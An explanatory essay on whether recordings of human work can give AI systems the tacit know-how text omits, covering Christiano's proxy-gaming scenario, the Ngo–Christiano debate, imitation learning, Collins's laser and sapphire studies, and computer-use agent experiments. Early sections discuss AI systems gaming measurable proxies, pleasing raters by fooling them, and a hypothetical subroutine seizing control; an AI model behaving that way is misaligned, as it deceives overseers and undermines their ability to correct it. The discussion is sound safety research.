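# Can recordings of human behaviour teach AI systems what written text leaves out?

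## What does text leave out, and why does it matter for AI?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know about human work from text: books, web pages, computer code, manuals, and sample answers that people write to train them. Much of the skill in that work never gets written down. Developers could respond by training AI systems on other records of what people do, such as screen recordings, video, workplace records and logs of people using AI. It is still unclear whether those records capture the missing skill. This matters for AI safety because one way to build AI that pursues goals nobody can measure is to have it copy people who already pursue them.

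When a magazine editor decides that a draft isn't ready, part of her skill is recorded in text. The magazine has a style guide, she marks corrections in the margin, and she sends the writer a note complaining that the middle section drags and that nobody in the piece disagrees with its main source. A language model could learn from all of this if the magazine shared it. But she doesn't write in the note that she slowed down at the sixth paragraph, went back, and felt that the writer was surer than the evidence allowed. She also leaves out that this writer always hands in a thin draft and fixes it when pushed, and that the company in the story threatened to sue last spring. She may not even be able to explain how she knew the piece wasn't ready. Her decision to hold it also leaves little trace, since the published issues contain only the articles that passed.

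### Goals that are easy to measure

The editor wants a good article, but no quick test can confirm that she has one. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI could put aims like hers at a growing disadvantage. In his example, anyone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him, see which ones work, and do more of those. It is harder to measure success in helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the answer depends on whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. The helper has to understand that question, because trial and error is not enough to answer it. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well.

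Reported crime is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, and pursuing a proxy hard can improve the measure without achieving the goal. People pursued proxies long before computers, but Christiano claims that machine learning widens the gap between proxy and goal because it lets them search a huge number of strategies for whichever scores best. In his scenario, institutions hand more and more decisions to such systems, and for a while the results are good and people really do get richer. Then the proxies stop tracking the goals. For example, a law-enforcement system that has to reduce complaints ends up suppressing them. People notice and patch the proxies until the whole arrangement is too complicated for human reasoning to patch, then hand the patching to trial and error as well, with its own easily measured target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone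 wrong.

The technical cause of this is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward. The system makes many attempts, a program or a person scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a great many scores that take little effort to produce. AI researcher Jason Wei has a rule of thumb, which he calls verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five requirements: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions instead of merely passing or failing them. Judging whether an article is ready falls well short on nearly all of these.

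As evidence, Wei observes that almost all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and that AI has so far solved most of them. This support is weaker than it sounds because, as he also notes, a benchmark that failed those conditions would have struggled to become popular. The benchmarks show that AI gets good at what people can check, but they provide little evidence about how fast it improves at everything else.

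Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, points out that Christiano's story leaves unclear why society could not change course and how bad the result would be. He offers predictive policing as a present-day example. Police departments with crime targets and tight budgets use software that is biased against people of colour because nobody knows how to build software that pursues fairness. A chief who dropped it would probably see reported crime rise and his own career prospects worsen. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that people might on reflection prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased humans, and Clarke accepted the point. The catastrophe remains speculative, but its premise, that our ability to pursue measurable goals is improving faster than our ability to pursue unmeasurable ones, is much better supported. That premise is enough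 to make the editor's situation a problem.

### What makes an aim fuzzy

A goal is a fuzzy aim if no quick, reliable measurement can confirm that it has been achieved. This can happen either because the goal itself is unclear or because the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether anyone has achieved it, according to *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place.

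"Hard to check" covers two different problems. Sometimes an agreed test exists but is slow or expensive. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day its author finishes it, but six months later it is clear whether its predictions came true. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. For other aims, there is no agreed test. Experts disagree about whether a research agenda is any good, and they may still disagree two years later. The fairness of a hiring process is probably like this too.

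AI developers will probably master slow and expensive tasks before tasks with no agreed test of success, because with enough time and money they can get the results and train on them. Recordings of skilled people are helpful but not essential for the slow and expensive tasks. Where no agreed test exists, they may be the only thing to train on. Most real jobs involve both kinds of task. For example, an editor can wait to see whether an article needs a correction, but waiting won't settle whether it was worth publishing.

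People may also call a task uncheckable just because current systems are bad at it. For example, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) asked twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs argue about which digit an image shows. The researcher gave each model three attempts and graded every attempt against 14 requirements. Judged only on whether the reproduction was correct, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and then most succeeded. Judged by the number of requirements met, the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that a grader could not have told them apart, and in 2023 the task would have looked like one that no automatic score could train models to do. This warning is useful but limited, because somebody could write the 14 requirements by referring to a finished experiment, while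 the editor has no such list.

### Does training on measurable tasks carry over?

Christiano's argument also depends on the assumption that a system trained on measurable tasks will keep pursuing measurable things. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disputed this in early 2021, and Christiano replied at length.

Ngo observed that an AI capable enough to steer a society would have to be very flexible. People have this flexibility, and they learn vague new concepts from a few examples and some verbal instruction. Ngo asked why an equally flexible machine would be able to hide police failures from the public but be impossible to direct toward preventing crime.

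Ngo's best argument is that the training data would do little to teach a motive like "reduce reports of crime". Feedback on tasks that take months or years is scarce, so developers will train mostly on short tasks and rely on the lessons carrying over. But reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing to do with reducing it over ten years, whereas "follow the instructions" applies to tasks of any subject or length. Ngo argued that if any motive carries over to long tasks with unmeasurable results, it should be this one, which doesn't particularly favour what people can measure. He added that people will study a released system far more carefully than they can grade each training example, and that a system never trained against those later judgements will have had no practice at gaming them.

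Christiano replied that the same training data can just as well teach a system to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. This is the same as following instructions as long as the rater sees everything, but when a result looks good and isn't, pleasing the rater earns the higher score. Careful study after release does not obviously help. Judging results after a year is the same kind of measurement as judging them after a month, so a system might generalise from one to the other and still not generalise to what people really care about, which they cannot measure or even define cleanly. Both lessons also produce behaviour that looks fine, so developers could not tell from results which training method had taught a system to follow instructions.

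They did not settle the disagreement, but each conceded something. Ngo granted that pleasing the rater earns more reward than following the intended lesson when the two conflict, but thought that for most of its training a system would be too poor at fooling people for this to matter much. Christiano put the chance of a system learning the intended lesson, if developers really try, at between a quarter and three quarters. They disagree about what a system learns from examples that fit two different lessons. Recordings do not resolve that question, because a recording of someone at work usually fits several accounts of what the person was trying to do.

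### Copying people instead of scoring them

If scores are the problem, developers could try imitation learning, which doesn't need them. Engineers collect examples of people doing a task and adjust the system until its choices match theirs. To train a system to edit articles, for example, they would need examples of good editors' work but wouldn't have to define a good article.

Many AI systems already learn by copying people. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object-recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Language models do this too. In the first and largest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next piece of text that somebody wrote, and many then learn to copy example answers written by human experts.

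Imitating people is attractive as a route to safe AI. Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does it. Such a system would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the fullest case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Most of the counter-arguments they consider involve some part of the imitator developing its own goals. In one, a subroutine that decides what the system should attend to seizes control of the world to make better predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this subroutine would never have seen its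 choices affect anything outside the computation, so it would have no reason to think they could.

Even if all of that is right, the argument is only about extinction, and it depends on the imitation being good. A system that copies editors could still write bad articles. Christiano himself concluded that the copycat was seriously flawed, because a machine can seldom match a person exactly and its closest approximation may be useless.

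A more basic objection is that an imitator can copy only what its examples contain. Christiano noticed that the human has inputs the AI lacks, but thought this manageable because the system can predict the person's behaviour as well as possible from the inputs it does have. In the editor's case, the system would have to guess whether she will run the piece without the system having any information about the threatened lawsuit. A system that learns from text alone is in a stranger position because it copies people writing, which makes it more like someone writing the editor's memoirs than like the editor at work.

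### Four things that people leave out

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, called the missing part tacit knowledge, and wrote that we can know more than we can tell. LessWrong's *Tacit Knowledge* entry limits the term to knowledge that instruction cannot properly transmit, such as the ability to assess a startup. For deciding what to record, it is more useful to define tacit knowledge broadly, as know-how that a person uses but has not put into words, whether or not they could.

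That breadth comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who thinks Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it needed to be. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) sorts tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective types, according to what keeps people from writing it down. Adding one more type to these three gives four things that text tends to lack.

The least interesting kind of missing knowledge is know-how that nobody bothered to write down. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge and stresses in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because somebody is keeping it secret or because the expert does not realise the learner needs to hear it. An editor, for example, may always read the last paragraph first and never have thought to mention it. Asking her about her work would gradually reveal this kind of knowledge.

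People also have know-how that they cannot put into words. Collins's somatic kind covers what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. He holds that people could in principle spell this out too, since a scientist can describe the mechanics of balance even though the rider can't. The editor's feeling that a paragraph is off fits his category only loosely, because it isn't especially bodily. But she too would struggle to explain it, so interviewing her will not help much. This need not be a problem for an AI system that imitates her, because it learns from examples rather than explanations.

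Know-how can also be held collectively, in a community's shared practice. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book, explains that Collins locates this kind of knowledge in society rather than in any individual. Collins's examples are about standards. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move, because the group decides which moves count as right. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The editor's "ready" is a judgement of this kind. Collins believes that nobody will be able to make such knowledge explicit for the foreseeable future. Yet one of his own examples is the rules for language, and language models now write fluently after learning from text that never fully set out those rules, so a machine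 may be able to learn a practice from enough examples even if no one can state it.

The added category is private facts that the person acted on. Collins would presumably count the threatened lawsuit as a secret, and so as relational knowledge, but it belongs in a separate category because it is a fact about one article rather than know-how. Without that fact, a system learning from the editor's decision would wrongly conclude that the prose was at fault. When a recording lacks such facts, this report calls them its hidden context.

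These mostly occur together, Collins insists, and to a learner they all feel alike: the only way to get them is to spend time with someone who has them, as apprentices in laboratories do. An AI system cannot do quite that. What it can have is a behavioural trace, a record of what someone did (clicks, keystrokes, edits, movements) as opposed to what they wrote about it. The main sources are:

- Screen recordings of computer work, often with the mouse and keyboard events attached. Engineers cut these into trajectories, which are time-ordered sequences of observations and actions from one attempt at a task.
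- Video of physical work.
- Workplace records that an organisation keeps anyway, such as revision histories and support tickets.
- Demonstrations, meaning trajectories that a person produces in order to show how a task is done.
- Interaction logs, which are records of a person's exchanges with an AI system, including edits, retries and ratings.

A screen recording of the editor would show her pause at the sixth paragraph, and the revision history would show every change she made. Neither would show the lawsuit, unless she opened the lawyer's email during the recording.

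## What do apprentices learn that readers of the manual do not?

An apprentice works beside someone who already has the skill, while a reader of the manual gets only what somebody wrote down. People have long learned both ways, so researchers have been able to study what the reader misses. Their findings also help show which parts of an apprenticeship a recording could replace.

### Building a laser from the published papers

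One of the best-known cases is the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but in dense gas electricity tends to form a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 and announced its solution in early 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built one could build the simpler version in a few days.

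In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins, the sociologist who sorted tacit knowledge into types, traced how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the lasers. He interviewed people at each, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached them. The laser suited his purpose because it either worked or didn't, so nobody could argue about whether a laboratory had succeeded.

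Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one did it through visits, phone calls or people moving between laboratories. In four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, somebody went to work at another laboratory for a while. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and they failed both times.

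Contact with people who had built a working laser didn't guarantee success either. Visitors often went home, failed, and had to call or visit again, partly because the people who had succeeded didn't know which features of their lasers mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British group found them impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked.

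Other details, such as the length of a wire, mattered more than readers of the papers would have guessed. The laser's circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires are. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that a builder working from the diagram would naturally leave a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

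Scientists kept some of what the papers left out secret. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Another admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. Collins also chose a new experimental field because he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see there, and he says the field is not typical of science. So the study shows that papers were not enough for these laboratories, but it can't show how much a frank and thorough author could have put in them. When Collins was writing, an American group had just started work from an unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers, and they began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances.

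### Measuring sapphire

A later case involved less deliberate secrecy, and what the visitors learned is better documented. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows physicists who were trying to measure the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q describes how slowly a material's vibrations die away, so a crystal with a high Q rings for a long time. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Nobody outside Moscow had got above roughly 50 million, and some Western scientists had begun to doubt the Russian results.

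To make the measurement, a physicist hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the cylinder ringing and times how fast the vibration fades. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is, so most of the skill is in hanging the cylinder.

In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high Q in either place. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left them, and reached a Q of only 20 million. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had told them. They carried on anyway, because working beside him had convinced them he knew what he was doing. In June 1999, after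 another week with him and about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins describes what they had picked up from him:

- **Patience.** The Glasgow group used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning. Checkhov would go on for days, changing things by tiny amounts, before he believed it.
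- **A rougher vacuum.** They had been pumping for two and a half hours before each run. He halved that, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement.
- **Short threads.** They had copied the long suspensions of real detectors. Very short ones are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.
- **Fine Chinese silk.** They had used steel piano wire.
- **Grease.** Checkhov wiped lard on the thread, or ran it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group found by trial and error that only some people's skin produced the right grease, and recorded in the laboratory notebook whose they had used.

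Some of this was already in print. In a 1985 book, the Moscow group mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily have taken for a simplified drawing. Western readers had no way to tell that these details mattered and hundreds of others didn't. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask.

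After one slightly disappointing run, a Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease on the crystal and judged that there hadn't been quite enough, but he couldn't say how much would have been enough. Collins classes knowing the right amount as ostensive knowledge, meaning that somebody has to show it to you.

Laboratories could also succeed without visits. An Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. But Checkhov gave Glasgow a much faster route and a reason to keep going.

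### How much experts leave out when they explain

Collins's cases involve a handful of laboratories, and he didn't try to measure how much the papers left out. Researchers in surgical training have tried to measure such omissions with cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled performance. An analyst goes back through the procedure with the expert and asks specific questions about what they were thinking.

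Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching trainees to perform a colonoscopy. The surgeons were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, an analyst interviewed all three and drew up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decision points. While teaching, the surgeon who did best mentioned 61% of the steps and 43% of the decisions, and explained how to do 50% of the steps. The other two explained how to do 30% and 26% of the steps, and mentioned 25% and 38% of the decisions.

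A second study found much the same for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three more surgeons helped produce the checklist this time, so it didn't rest only on the people being tested. According to *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, the teachers described 44% of the steps on average without prompting and 66% with it.

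Both studies are tiny. In the colonoscopy study, the checklist came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst, and other experts might have produced a different list. But the method probably understates what is missing. Every checklist item is something an expert eventually said in an interview, so the percentages count only omissions that experts were able to put into words.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute what experts leave out to practice. Beginners follow a procedure step by step and can recite the steps. After years of repetition, the steps run together and no longer need attention, so the expert has nothing to report. If that is right, the people most worth learning from may be especially bad at noticing their omissions.

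### Do people know why they did it?

Besides leaving things out, people give confident explanations that are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

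In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such sets of words, memorising the pairs doubled the chance of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked for their reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson reversed Polanyi's remark and said that we sometimes tell more than we can know. They concluded that people asked for their reasons work out a plausible cause, much as an observer would, rather than look the reasons up in memory.

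Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that this does not apply to all expertise. If it did, asking an editor why she held an article would be close to useless. People can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. They cannot report what they never attended to, and if an experimenter presses them for it, or waits too long, they will guess. Most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked for such guesses. For example, a shopper who never thought about the order of the stockings has no memory of it to report.

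People report their own thinking much more accurately when they talk while they work. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people sorted cards while stating the rule they were using, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people how they had chosen between options such as homes to rent, and checked the answers against computer models of their actual choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, they argue that people have more insight into such choices than the classic theories allow.

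I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that people can report what they were attending to, and both expect unreliable answers when people are asked about causes they never noticed. Ericsson and Simon also say that thinking aloud misses steps that have become automatic, which fits the surgeons, who left out most of their decisions even while thinking aloud. So what an editor says while reading a draft is probably reliable but incomplete, and if someone asks her about it months later, she may give a fuller explanation that is partly made up.

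### The parts of an apprenticeship

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger argued that apprentices learn mainly by taking part in real work, starting with small jobs, rather than from explanations. Apprentice tailors in Liberia began by finishing garments, such as by sewing on buttons, and only later learned to cut the cloth, where a mistake costs more. In Lave and Wenger's account, access to skilled work matters a great deal. In one American supermarket, trainee butchers spent their days wrapping meat where they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting it, and they learned little about cutting.

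Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman, in *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1989), asked how schools could teach reading, writing and mathematics the way apprentices learn a trade. This is harder than teaching tailoring because most of a mathematician's work can't be seen. They proposed that teachers think aloud as they work, coach students as they try, give them help and gradually withdraw it, and have them explain and compare their own methods. One of their examples is Alan Schoenfeld, who let his students bring him mathematics problems he hadn't seen before. The students watched him try approaches that failed, which textbook solutions leave out.

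These accounts suggest that an apprentice watches, tries the work, gets corrected, asks why, and lives with the consequences. A passive recording provides only the watching.

A recording can supply that one very well, because a learner can replay it and a developer can collect recordings of thousands of experts, while Glasgow learned from only one, Checkhov. A film of his visit would have shown the short thread, the silk and the lard. It might even have taught patience, if nobody had edited out the failed runs. It would have been worse at showing how much grease to use, since that depends on looking closely at the crystal and on having seen the results of too much and too little.

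Learners have to try the work themselves, and AI systems can often do this without a teacher. For example, a system that has watched people write software can write a program and run it. But practice only helps if learners can tell how it went, and even then progress can be slow. The laser builders could tell immediately whether their laser worked, and they still failed for months. An apprentice editor who gets an article wrong may never find out from the article itself, so she depends much more on the next part, correction.

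Correction has to respond to the learner's own mistakes. The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that Checkhov would watch them work at their own apparatus and suggest a small change, and the result would improve. Checkhov would also warn them that some other change would make it worse, and it did. A film made in Moscow could not have contained these corrections, because they responded to mistakes made in Glasgow. A recorded lesson is better because it includes corrections, but they address another learner's mistakes. Some training methods deal with this by having the expert advise on situations the system has got into. These methods need an available expert, so old recordings alone are not enough.

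Asking why also needs a live teacher, and the evidence on self-reports suggests treating the teacher's answers with some suspicion. Questions still help because they fix mismatched salience. The group that phoned to check the tolerances was asking about the one thing it needed to know, which the paper's writers could not have predicted. An expert who narrates a recording has the same problem, because she answers only the questions she expects.

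The last part, sharing the consequences, is the hardest to judge because none of the studies here separates its effect from everything else that happens in a workplace. An apprentice is still there when the customer complains or the patient recovers, and has to help put things right. This connects a decision with its results and gives the apprentice a reason to care about them. Most recordings end with the task, though developers could attach later outcomes to them.

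The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the other four. Nobody compared a laboratory that received a film of Checkhov with one that Checkhov visited. The conclusion that recordings only let a learner watch follows from what a recording is. How much a learner loses by only watching is still unknown and will differ between tasks.

### Could somebody just write it down?

All this evidence can also be read as a weaker case for direct contact, because most of what Glasgow learned would now fit on half a page. The instructions would be to use a short silk thread with a little lard, do trial runs in a rough vacuum, and expect to spend days making small adjustments. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that retold the sapphire dispute, called the significance of knowledge passed on by direct contact "moot".

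Collins himself thinks that a good deal of tacit knowledge stops being tacit. Scientists work out why a habit matters and start mentioning it, or a company packages the experiment so that nobody needs the skill. He even suggested that a paper could show how much patience an experiment takes by reporting, for example, that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that success now usually takes about seven runs. Trying to repeat someone else's work can also reveal hidden skills. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating earlier experiments and found that the work pushed them to reflect on the role of tacit knowledge.

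The surgical research supports this view too. The cricothyrotomy teachers described more steps when prompted, and a list pooled from several experts included more than any one expert's. For another procedure, inserting a shunt into the main artery of the thigh, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports that this kind of interview produced descriptions about 70% more complete. Sullivan and colleagues mention two randomised studies in which trainees learned better from courses built on such interviews. The main obstacle is the time required, which they put at 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. That is a lot for a hospital, but it might be manageable for an AI developer, particularly if an AI system can do the interviewing.

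If the sceptics are right, recordings are mainly useful as raw material for better text. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, for example, researchers showed nine experts clips of heart bypass operations and interviewed them about what they would be thinking at each stage. The interviews yielded 137 mental processes, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. A language model could learn from the write-up without seeing the video.

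I expect this to work for most of what experts leave out, because most of it seems to be things they could say but don't. It works less well for judgements of degree. For example, the colonoscopy checklist includes deciding how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The interviews identified that decision, so a trainee who reads the list will know to look out for it. But the list doesn't include a number, and she will probably have to learn how hard is too hard by using the scope beside a surgeon who can tell her to stop.

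## Do recordings of computer work add anything to written instructions?

Interviews can recover much of what experts leave out, but they take a lot of time. Recordings might recover it in less time, and computer work is the easiest place to test this. Everything a person does to a computer passes through the mouse, keyboard and screen, and software can log all three. A computer-use agent is an AI system that also operates software through them, so it can repeat exactly what the person did.

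Recordings help these agents, mainly by supplying steps that the instructions left out. In the most thorough test so far, the agent received all of that help as text. There is much less evidence that agents learn judgement from recordings, partly because nearly every experiment used tasks that a program or a fixed marking scheme can grade.

### From a screen recording to training data

Video of a screen shows that a menu opened, but not which key or click opened it, so researchers also record the input. WorkRecorder, the recording software used in *Work2Skill* (2026), captures video of the screen, a log of mouse and keyboard events, and the interface labels that operating systems provide for screen readers used by blind people. The labels are needed because a mouse log contains only positions. If the window moves, a position 400 pixels from the left edge of the screen no longer identifies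 the "Calendar" button, but the button's label still does, on any screen.

The software then has to line these up in time. WorkRecorder measures all times from the first frame of video and leaves out any pauses in the recording. If the person is working on a second machine, it won't start when the two clocks differ by more than two seconds. It identifies what someone clicked on by looking up the button or field under the pointer. Some programs don't report this, and WorkRecorder can then use the nearest interface event within three seconds, so even a detailed log contains some guesswork.

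Next, it groups the raw events into actions. A press and a release become a click, and a run of keystrokes becomes one typing action. It pairs many of the actions with a still image from around the moment they happened, and the result is a trajectory.

Developers can use a trajectory in two ways. One is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the person's next action from the recording so far. Training minimises the sum of −log p(recorded action | screens so far) over all steps. This sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the actions the person took.

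The other way, which involves no training, is to have a language model turn the recording into written instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. Developers call these instructions a skill. OpenAI already offers this as Record & Replay, and Anthropic as Record a skill.

### Guessing the actions from video

Most existing recordings of computer work are videos, such as YouTube tutorials, with no log of keys or clicks. To use them, researchers first have to recover the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the probability of each action given the screens before and after it. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the user probably clicked on it, and the model can infer this without information about why the user wanted the menu.

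Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) that this works on a large scale. They paid people to play the video game Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right on recordings it had not seen. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and trained a second model on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning. Paying people to record that much play would have cost millions of dollars. The inverse dynamics model would have worked nearly as well with 100 hours of paid play, which they estimated would cost about $2,000.

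The first model needed so little data because it used the frames both before and after each action. The second model had to predict the next action from past frames alone, and it needed roughly a hundred times as much data to predict actions equally well. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two tasks. The rules of the game are simple, but predicting a player's next move requires inferring what the player is trying to do. Labelling a video therefore recovers the player's actions but not their aim, which the cloned model still has to infer.

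The cloned model learned to chop trees, swim, hunt and raid villages, but it was slow. Players need a crafting table for most of the game's technology, and the model made 0.19 an hour while the paid players made 5.44. The team then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. With an extra round of copying videos of the early game, the model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. People made one in 12%, but the model was better than people at the earlier step of making an iron pickaxe. A model that started reinforcement learning without first copying people earned almost no points.

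Copying therefore made the system good enough to start learning from a score. Minecraft has obvious things to award points for. In work with no such score, the system would have stayed at the first stage, acting roughly as people do but not very well.

*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to ordinary software. A program browsed the web automatically and logged 600,000 examples of a screen, an action and the screen that followed, so the researchers didn't need paid players. Their inverse dynamics model chooses among six actions (click, release, scroll, type, wait and move) and fills in the position or the typed text. It was completely right 91.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The researchers used their model to turn 53,125 tutorial videos, covering 69 applications, into trajectories of screens and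 actions.

At 91.7% accuracy per step, only about 42% of ten-step trajectories would be entirely correct if errors were independent. The true error rate could also be higher, because the test examples came from web pages, while many of the videos show desktop programs.

The labels were still good enough to help. Training on the labelled videos raised the score of an agent called UI-TARS-1.5 from 27.3% to 31.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of automatically graded desktop tasks. When Song and colleagues trained it on the same videos with labels from an earlier, less accurate method, its score fell to 23.8%, lower than with no training on the videos.

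### One recording, turned into advice

*Work2Skill* is the closest available test of whether a recording adds anything to an instruction. People carried out 350 tasks while WorkRecorder recorded them. 64 tasks came from MyPCBench, a benchmark of everyday and office tasks such as booking a flight, and 286 came from OSWorld-Verified. The recordings averaged about two minutes for MyPCBench and 80 seconds for OSWorld-Verified. The researchers threw out any that missed a step or ended in the wrong state, a form of outcome screening (keeping only recordings that pass some test of success).

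For each recording, a language model wrote a skill. It could read the log, open the still images and sample the video, and return to any of them while drafting, but it could not see the marking scheme or test the skill. An agent then attempted the task with the original instruction and the skill, but without the recording. In the main experiment, the same model wrote the skill and attempted the task. The scores below are averages out of 100 and include partial credit. The score without the skill comes first, followed by the score with it.

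| Model | 64 everyday tasks | Altered versions of those 64 | 286 desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 → 85.27 | 73.45 → 81.75 | 74.47 → 81.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 → 86.20 | 83.30 → 87.23 | 79.23 → 82.34 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 → 44.56 | 42.94 → 51.58 | 32.52 → 36.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 → 34.11 | 27.80 → 36.25 | 27.48 → 33.41 |

Every model improved on every set. The middle column matters most because it shows that the skills were more than a list of clicks to repeat. They still helped in the altered versions, where the agent had to do a similar task in the same application, such as booking a flight to a different city on a different day, with a seat on the other side of the plane.

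How much a recording helped also depended on which model wrote the skills from it. On the everyday tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 85.27 with skills it had written itself and 75.81 with skills that the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings. The lower score was only about a point better than GPT-5.5's score with no skill.

GPT-5.5 might therefore have written equally good advice from the instruction alone, simply by planning ahead. *Work2Skill* has no comparison with advice written that way, which is its biggest gap. It does include a relevant experiment, in which the researchers removed parts of the evidence and had GPT-5.5 write the 64 skills again.

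Without the still images, the score fell by 10.63 points to 74.64, within a tenth of a point of the score with no skill. GPT-5.5 still planned ahead in that condition, had the log and could extract frames from the video, so planning alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Removing either the interface labels or the key log also lowered the score by at least 5 points. The key-log result is hard to interpret because the researchers removed the captions and click markers from the images at the same time.

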